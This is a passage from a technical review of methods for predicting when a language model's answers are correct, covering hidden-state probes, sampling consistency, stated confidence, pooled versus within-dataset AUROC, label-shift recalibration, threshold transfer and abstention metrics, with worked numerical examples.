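If the pooled AUROC is much higher than the average within-dataset AUROC, part of the pooled value comes from this cue, and the within-dataset average is the better guide to a single new domain. The pooled AUROC can also be lower than the within-dataset values. This happens when a signal ranks answers well in every dataset but gives generally higher scores in one where the model is less accurate. The signal's scores then transfer, but a single threshold for all datasets will not work.

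Pooling can inflate correlations between signals in the same way, as it did in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues.

Balancing the data before training keeps the predictor from using differences in accuracy between datasets as a cue. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) samples equal numbers of hallucinated and non-hallucinated answers from each dataset, which lowers the baseline that uses only the dataset's name to 0.5. The predictor's probabilities then need to be recalibrated.

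Even within one dataset, a predictor can score well by relying on cues such as length or problem level. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that two types of probe scored below a simple length rule in all 20 runs of a pooled evaluation. It also applied a stricter control to another probe, using a regression to predict the probe's log-odds from length, difficulty, problem source and two properties of the answer, then scoring only the residual. This control can remove too much, because a probe loses credit for correctly detecting difficulty.

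### Two answers to the same question

The most direct control for topic and difficulty is to compare right and wrong answers to the same question. The researcher samples several answers to each question, keeps the questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, and measures how often the predictor scores the right answer higher, where chance is 50%.

Miglani and colleagues averaged this measure over programming problems, so that problems with many attempts did not dominate. They also tested whether their probe merely recognised the style of working code. They made small changes to programs, such as replacing "<" with "<=", and measured how well the probe separated changed versions that still passed the tests from versions that failed. Its AUROC was 0.67 on one benchmark and 0.69 on the other, so it detects some errors that barely change the program's appearance.

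The meaning of a result near 50% depends on the signal. Semantic entropy and a probe on the prompt give every answer to a question the same score, so they cannot do better than chance on this test. They can still be useful, but only by telling questions apart, and the researcher has to check whether that ability transfers. The test is informative for a probe on the finished answer, the share of samples that agree with the answer, and stated confidence.

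The test also leaves out every question the model always gets wrong, so it contains no self-consistent errors, where a probe could help most.

### The study of looped language models

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) combined a question baseline with the same-question comparison. A looped model runs the same layers several times for each token. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. Kirin asked it to solve synthetic logic puzzles and trained a probe on the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, using only answers that had not stated a conclusion by that point.

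On 599 questions, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline using token probabilities. But the model gets puzzles wrong more often when they need more proof steps, and the baseline included no measure of difficulty. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 more questions and added six facts about each one to the baseline, including prompt length and the number of proof steps. The table shows the results on the held-out questions.

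| Comparison | Token probabilities and question facts | Hidden states | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across questions, AUROC | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 |
| Two answers to the same question, share in the right order | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Across questions, the hidden states added 0.053 to the baseline, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Without the question facts, they added 0.153 on the same data. The result is uncertain because only 59 of the 735 held-out answers were wrong. It also depends on how the software splits questions into folds, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of 31 random splits. One of the six question facts is which option is correct, which a deployed system would not know.

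The probe scored the right answer above a wrong answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs, so it detects more than question difficulty. But what it detects may be specific to this task. The wrong answer stated its conclusion earlier in 78% of all 237 pairs, and the probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, compared with 52% of the rest. A TF-IDF classifier reading the same 48 tokens did about as well as the probe, so much of this information is visible in the text.

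The signal did not clearly appear elsewhere. On GSM8K, where timing hardly differs between right and wrong answers, the probe ordered 53% of 253 pairs correctly. On a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it ordered 57% of 102 pairs correctly. Both confidence intervals include 50%, the rate expected by chance. A probe can therefore pass the same-question test in one domain by using a cue, such as hurried reasoning, that is weak or absent in another.

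Kirin also tested whether the early probe helps once several answers are available. Adding the probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold when the baseline already used agreement among four samples, each answer's length and probabilities, and the question facts. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.69 on answers that agreed with every other parseable sample, but only 36 of those 1,855 answers were wrong. Because the baseline used more than agreement, the result doesn't show that agreement alone makes the probe redundant.

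A control can fail unnoticed, as it did in Kirin's earlier analyses. These analyses compressed thousands of hidden-state values together with a few baseline features, which left the baseline features with almost no weight, so the "combined" probe was in effect a hidden-state probe. Compressing only the hidden states and adding the baseline features afterwards fixed the problem.

### Removing each signal on the target domain

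The researcher drops one signal, refits the combiner on the source domain and scores the target domain again. The worked example with independent signals gives these AUROC values:

| Signals used | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Without the probe | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Without consistency | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Without stated confidence | 0.90 | 0.65 |

A signal that helps on the source domain but hurts on the target domain, like the probe here, either relies on a domain cue or has too much weight in the combination. If removing a signal lowers both scores, its information transfers to the target. If neither score changes much, the signal is redundant or too weak to matter.

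If removing a signal improves the combination, the signal may be useless or may only have been given too much weight. For example, if the probe had kept a separation of 0.3 in the target domain, the combination would score 0.72. Dropping the probe would raise this to 0.77, but keeping it with the right weights would give 0.78. The harmful hidden-state features in CrossHallu were a clearer case because, used alone, they ranked one model's answers in the wrong order.

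### Comparing weights fitted on different domains

Fitting the same combiner separately on each domain shows whether the signals relate to correctness in the same way in each. The weights are comparable only if the signals are on the same fixed scale in every domain, and refitting on resampled questions shows how much the weights vary by chance.

If the weights are similar across domains and only the intercept differs, the signals separate right from wrong answers in the same way and the domains differ in accuracy. When a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 20% and nothing else changes, the intercept falls by 2.77 and the ranking within each domain stays the same. Recalibration can correct this shift. If the probe's weight is 1.5 on one domain and near 0 on another, the combiner has learned to rely on a signal that doesn't transfer.

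Negative weights are harder to interpret, especially when signals are correlated. In the worked example with a correlation of 0.5, the best target weights are −0.67 for the probe, 1.33 for consistency and 0.30 for stated confidence. The probe carries no information about correctness there, but it shares some of its noise with consistency, and subtracting it cancels part of that noise. This raises AUROC to 0.80, compared with 0.76 for consistency alone. To find out whether a probe with a negative weight ranks answers backwards, the researcher has to check whether its AUROC on its own is below 0.5.

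## Setting thresholds and adapting the predictor to a new domain

A correctness predictor can fail on a new domain in two ways. Its ranking can break down, so that wrong answers score as high as right ones. Or the ranking can hold while the probabilities, and any threshold set on them, no longer match how often the model is right. A few dozen labeled answers from the new domain are usually enough to fix the probabilities with Platt scaling or to choose a new threshold. Neither method can repair a broken ranking, because neither changes the order of the answers.

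### A threshold that stops working

Suppose a predictor has an AUROC of 0.80, and its scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread. On the source domain, 10% of the model's answers are wrong. The developer shows users every answer with a predicted probability of being right of at least 0.87. This includes 80% of the right answers and 36% of the wrong ones. On the target domain, 50% of the answers are wrong, but the score distributions for right and wrong answers are unchanged. The counts below are per 1,000 answers.

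| Domain and threshold | Right answers shown | Wrong answers shown | Share of all answers shown | Share of shown answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source, 0.87 | 720 | 36 | 76% | 5% |
| Target, 0.87 | 400 | 182 | 58% | 31% |
| Target, 0.87 after correcting the probabilities | 79 | 7 | 9% | 8% |
| Target, threshold chosen for 5% errors | 32 | 2 | 3% | 5% |

The AUROC is 0.80 in every row. The correction in the third row comes from Bayes' rule, as *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) explains:

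corrected log-odds = old log-odds + ln(r_T / (1 − r_T)) − ln(r_S / (1 − r_S))

Here r_S and r_T are the shares of correct answers in the source and target domains. If r_S is 90% and r_T is 50%, every log-odds falls by 2.20, so an answer that scored 0.87 has only a 43% chance of being correct.

The last row shows that, with correct thresholds, a system using this predictor can answer only 3% of the questions in the harder domain if it must keep errors at 5%. Answering more at that error rate would require a predictor that is better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

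A change in only the share of correct answers is called label shift. *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers* (2025) points out that label shift leaves AUROC unchanged. If a predictor's AUROC differs between two domains by more than chance would explain, something besides the model's accuracy has changed, and the formula above is not enough.

### Threshold transfer in HalluScan

*HalluScan* tested threshold transfer with six detectors on 600 answers from four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. For each domain, it chose the thresholds with the best F1 for flagging wrong answers, then applied them to the other domains. The table gives F1 averaged over the detectors. The last row gives the F1 of flagging every answer, which depends only on the error rates.

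| Threshold tuned on | Commonsense (2.5% wrong) | Open-domain (74% wrong) | Scientific (93% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Scientific | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None, every answer flagged | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Thresholds from the two domains with many errors seem to transfer well between them, but flagging every answer does better on both. *HalluScan* attributes the pattern to class frequency, which fits these numbers, and recommends a separate threshold for each domain. The results are weak evidence about whether the detectors' rankings transfer. The thresholds tuned on the scientific questions scored 0.85 there, below the 0.96 for flagging every answer, so the threshold search probably did not consider that option. The commonsense column is based on only five wrong answers, all from one model.

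The same study shows that the score with the best calibration may not rank answers best. Semantic entropy had the lowest ECE, 0.083, but an AUROC of only 0.527. Agreement among samples had a higher AUROC, 0.638, but also a higher ECE, 0.372.

### Measures for deciding when to abstain

The last two columns of the first table show coverage, the share of questions a system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises selective risk too.

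The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage. Suppose a predictor ranks five answers, from most to least trusted, as right, right, wrong, right, wrong. Answering only the top-ranked question, then the top two, and so on gives risks of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40, which average 0.197. A perfect ranking would put both wrong answers last, but its AURC would still be 0.130 because high coverage includes them.

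*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) therefore introduced excess AURC (E-AURC), which subtracts the perfect ranking's AURC and gives 0.067 in this example. E-AURC still depends on the model's accuracy. A random ranking has an E-AURC of about 0.09 when 10% of answers are wrong and 0.35 when 50% are, so values from different domains are not comparable.

Phillips and colleagues measured the gap between target and actual error rates. Target calibration error (TCE) is the average size of that gap over a range of targets. If targets of 5%, 10% and 20% produce actual error rates of 9%, 12% and 18%, TCE is 0.027. TCE doesn't distinguish a system that is too cautious from one that is too lax, so a developer should also check the direction of each gap.

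A better ranking does not guarantee a lower TCE. On BioASQ, adding the probe roughly doubled Qwen's TCE, even though it slightly improved the ranking (E-AURC fell from 0.210 to 0.202).

Some models decline questions without using a threshold, so they have a single pair of coverage and risk values instead of a curve. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares the risk of such a model with that of a threshold-based system whose threshold is set to give the same coverage.

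### With no data from the target domain

The developer can still choose weights that account for the probe getting worse on a new domain, for example by applying the out-of-fold method with whole domains as folds. For each source domain, the developer trains a probe on the other domains and uses it to score that domain. They then fit the combiner on these scores, with one shared set of weights and a separate intercept for each domain. The intercepts keep the combiner from giving a signal more weight just because it separates easy domains from hard ones. The weight on the probe then reflects how well probes work on domains they were not trained on.

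The earlier worked example shows this effect. On the source domain, the separations were 1.5 for the probe, 1.0 for consistency and 0.3 for stated confidence. Only the probe's weight changes between rows.

| Weight on the probe | AUROC on the source domain | AUROC on a target where the probe fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, best for the source | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| 0.5, a cap set by hand | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.3, if probes keep a separation of 0.3 on left-out domains | 0.84 | 0.76 |
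| 0, no probe | 0.77 | 0.77 |

A cap of 0.5 lowers performance by 0.03 on familiar questions and recovers most of the loss on the new domain. None of the studies discussed here has tested the cap or left-out-domain weights on the three signals.

The closest evidence comes from an older paper, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, in which Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD and an unfamiliar dataset. They fitted a random forest to predict the model's errors from the passage length, the answer length and the five highest output probabilities. With the threshold set for 80% accuracy, the system answered 48.2% of questions using the model's raw probability, 53.7% using a forest trained only on SQuAD, and 56.1% when half the forest's training data came from a third dataset.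 Training on errors from one unfamiliar domain helped on another, especially when the two were similar.

The forest outperformed the raw probability because the test questions came from a mixture of two sources. A raw probability of 0.6 meant about 80% accuracy on SQuAD and 45% on the unfamiliar data, so no single threshold suited both. When the test questions came from only one source, the forest had almost no advantage. A developer whose users ask only about the new domain should therefore expect less from this method.

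Falling back on consistency is the simplest choice, and the transfer results support it because sampled semantic entropy usually beat probes trained on other domains. It can fail when a model's samples hardly vary. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, found that all ten samples fell into a single group on 40% of 790 TruthfulQA questions. Sampling cannot rank those answers, while the entropy of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.60. The share of such questions was 28.5% for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-14B and 1% for its base version, but also only 1% for an instruction-tuned Mistral model. A developer should therefore measure it for the model in use, which requires no labels. Liu's correctness labels agreed only moderately with the reference answers, so the AUROC figures are rough.

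Sampling consistency can also be lower on right answers than on wrong ones. In *HalluScan*, the small models' semantic entropy was slightly higher when they answered correctly. The study reversed the score before reporting results, but a developer without labeled answers would not have known to do so.

Whichever signals remain, setting the threshold still requires a guess at the model's accuracy. A cautious, untested approach is to assume a low accuracy, such as 50%, correct the probabilities with the formula above, and relax the assumption once graded answers are available.

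### With unlabelled questions from the target domain

A developer can rescale each signal for the new domain by subtracting the target mean and dividing by the target standard deviation, both estimated from unlabelled questions, instead of using the source values. In a logistic regression, the new mean shifts every answer's log-odds by the same amount, so it changes the probabilities but not the ranking. The new standard deviation changes the signal's weight.

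Suppose the average agreement rate is 0.85 on the source, where 90% of answers are right, and 0.55 on the target, where 50% are. Rescaling gives the average target answer the same value as the average source answer, so the predictor again returns about 0.9 despite the real fall in accuracy. The same rescaling would have been correct if agreement had fallen only because answers were longer and the grouping step split them more often. The developer needs labels to tell these two cases apart. Rescaling also erases real differences between domains when the developer applies it separately to each one and then ranks their answers together.

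Dividing by a small standard deviation can also magnify noise. If nearly every answer in the target domain has an agreement rate of 0.9 or 1.0, rescaling magnifies the difference between those two rates, even though a single stray sample can cause it.

A reasonable but untested compromise is to rescale the probe's log-odds, because their level has no fixed meaning in a new domain, and leave the agreement rate unchanged. Rescaling does not fix a probe that ranks wrong answers above correct ones, as CrossHallu's failures after rescaling show.

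Another approach estimates the model's accuracy on the target domain from the scores alone. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) shows that an older iterative method works well once the probabilities are calibrated. The method starts from the accuracy on the source domain, corrects every probability using the current accuracy estimate, takes the average as the new estimate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

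The earlier forecaster assigned 0.9 to half of its answers and 0.5 to the other half, and 70% were right overall. Suppose that on the target it assigns 0.9 to only 35% of answers and 0.5 to the rest. The first estimate of accuracy is the average probability, 0.64. The next is 0.59, and the estimates settle at 0.385. The correction lowers 0.9 to 0.71 and 0.5 to 0.21. The plain average of the scores would have overstated accuracy by about 25 points.

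This estimate is right only under label shift. If the share of high scores fell because the probe had drifted, the estimated accuracy would fall even if the true accuracy had not changed. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) tested the method in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, but on text classifiers rather than correctness predictors, and under simulated pure label shift, the most favourable case. For Jev, a hosted model that assigns probabilities to a given list of options, the method lowered calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech. The effect was not significant on the other three datasets. Recalibrating with labelled data helped far more.

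*Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) trains a model to read a few unlabelled questions from a narrow topic and return a function for adjusting confidence on that topic. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between answers to calibrate without labels. When the language changed, its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. A variant built on token probabilities had a good ECE on familiar data but did worse than raw token probabilities when moved between mathematics datasets. The relationship between token probability and agreement seems to change from one dataset to another.

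### With 50 to 200 labelled answers

The labels should come from a random sample of target questions. If people grade only the answers the predictor was unsure about, the sample will give a wrong estimate of the model's accuracy.

The first step is to refit only the intercept, by adding the same constant to every log-odds so that the average predicted probability equals the share of correct answers in the sample. Because this estimates only one number, 50 labels are enough to find a large shift. When half the answers are correct, the standard error of the constant is about 0.28, much smaller than the shift of 2.20 in the first example.

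The next step is to refit the weights. Doing this from scratch is risky with only 50 labels, because the simpler combiners that Chauhan and colleagues tested usually needed 100 to 300 labels to stabilize. A safer option, also untested here, is to penalize each weight for moving away from its value in the source domain.

The last step is to compare the combination with and without the probe, using cross-validation on the new labels. The table shows how much can be concluded from a sample. Its figures are for an assumed case in which half the answers are right, the probe's AUROC is near 0.57, and 58% of answers pass the threshold and are shown.

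| Labels | Standard error of the accuracy estimate | Standard error of the probe's AUROC | Highest plausible risk if no shown answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 5% |
| 200 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 3% |

The last column is a 95% upper limit. With fifty labels, a developer can detect a badly reversed probe but cannot reliably distinguish a useless probe from one with an AUROC of 0.64, the break-even value in the worked example. Unless the labels show a clear benefit, the developer should keep the probe's weight small. Retraining the probe itself takes more labels. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that their neuron-based detector needs new labels and retraining in every new domain.

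### Sampling only the unclear cases

Sampling takes most of the compute, so a system can use the probe and stated confidence first and sample only when they don't clearly indicate whether the answer is correct. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes this design for a task other than predicting correctness. A probe decides the clear cases, and any case whose score falls within a band around the threshold goes to a model that takes more compute to run. Passing on more cases lowers the error rate up to a point and then raises it, although the differences between methods were mostly within the error bars.

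For short answers, the answer, the confidence reply and each sample can each be counted as one generation, and the probe adds almost no computation. If the system draws 10 samples only for unclear questions, and these make up a share u of all questions, it runs an average of 2 + 10u generations per question, compared with 12 when it samples every question.

| Share of questions sampled | Generations per question | Saving |
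|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 67% |
| 40% | 6 | 50% |
| 80% | 10 | 17% |

The saving on comparisons of meaning is probably smaller, because unclear questions tend to produce more varied samples, which need more comparisons.

The share of questions sent to sampling can change on a new domain. If the band of probe scores is fixed and the scores move towards the middle, more questions go to sampling and compute use rises. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) instead sends on a fixed percentage of cases around the median score, which fixes the amount of extra compute. The paper does not recommend this rule for a deployed system.

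Published savings from routing or staging correctness predictors are tentative. *HalluScan* routes 40% of questions to a text classifier that needs no extra generations and the rest to methods that need five, for an average of three. It estimates an AUROC of 0.634 for this routing, compared with 0.688 for using the best single method on every question. The study did not measure the routed system, and the estimate is an average of the three methods' AUROCs, weighted by their share of questions. Liu reports a 57% saving from a staged design that starts with token entropy, but calls it exploratory.

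Liu's results also show why a first stage may not transfer. On GSM8K, answering only the best-scoring half of the questions raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.2%. On TruthfulQA, the same score had an AUROC of 0.52, so a first stage tuned on arithmetic would accept answers there almost at random. Stated confidence may not help the first stage either, because the model that Cacioli tested stated near-maximum confidence in almost every answer. On an unfamiliar domain, it is safer to sample every question until labels show that the first stage works.

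### Answers that are wrong in every sample

Agreement alone should never be enough to pass an answer, because every self-consistent error has perfect agreement. Suppose 560 of 1,000 answers have unanimous samples, and 60 of those 560 are wrong. A system that shows all unanimous answers has a risk of about 11%, and no agreement threshold can lower it, because all 560 answers have the same agreement score.

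The system needs a second signal to reject some of these answers. A probe might rank them with an AUROC of 0.81, as probes did on self-consistent errors from their own domain. A threshold that keeps 80% of the right answers would then leave 400 right and 21 wrong, a risk of 5%. If the AUROC were 0.57, which is typical of a transferred probe, the same rule would leave 43 wrong answers and a risk of 10%, so it would discard 100 right answers and barely reduce the risk.

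Stopping sampling early makes the problem worse. *Scaling with Confidence* (2026) adds up the stated confidence behind each distinct answer and stops sampling once the leading answer is far enough ahead. This method is meant to choose a good answer with little compute, not to predict correctness. A wrong answer that the model repeats with high confidence would meet the stopping rule soonest, so it would be checked against the fewest samples.

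In a new domain, a system can send unanimous answers to a checker that does not share the model's mistakes, such as a retrieved document, a person or a language model from another provider. Chauhan assigns errors that are both consistent and probable to an independent judge for the same reason. Checking every unanimous answer is expensive, and most checks would find no error, so a developer may have to check only high-stakes questions and a random sample of the rest. None of the studies discussed here has tested this as the last stage of a system that combines the three signals.
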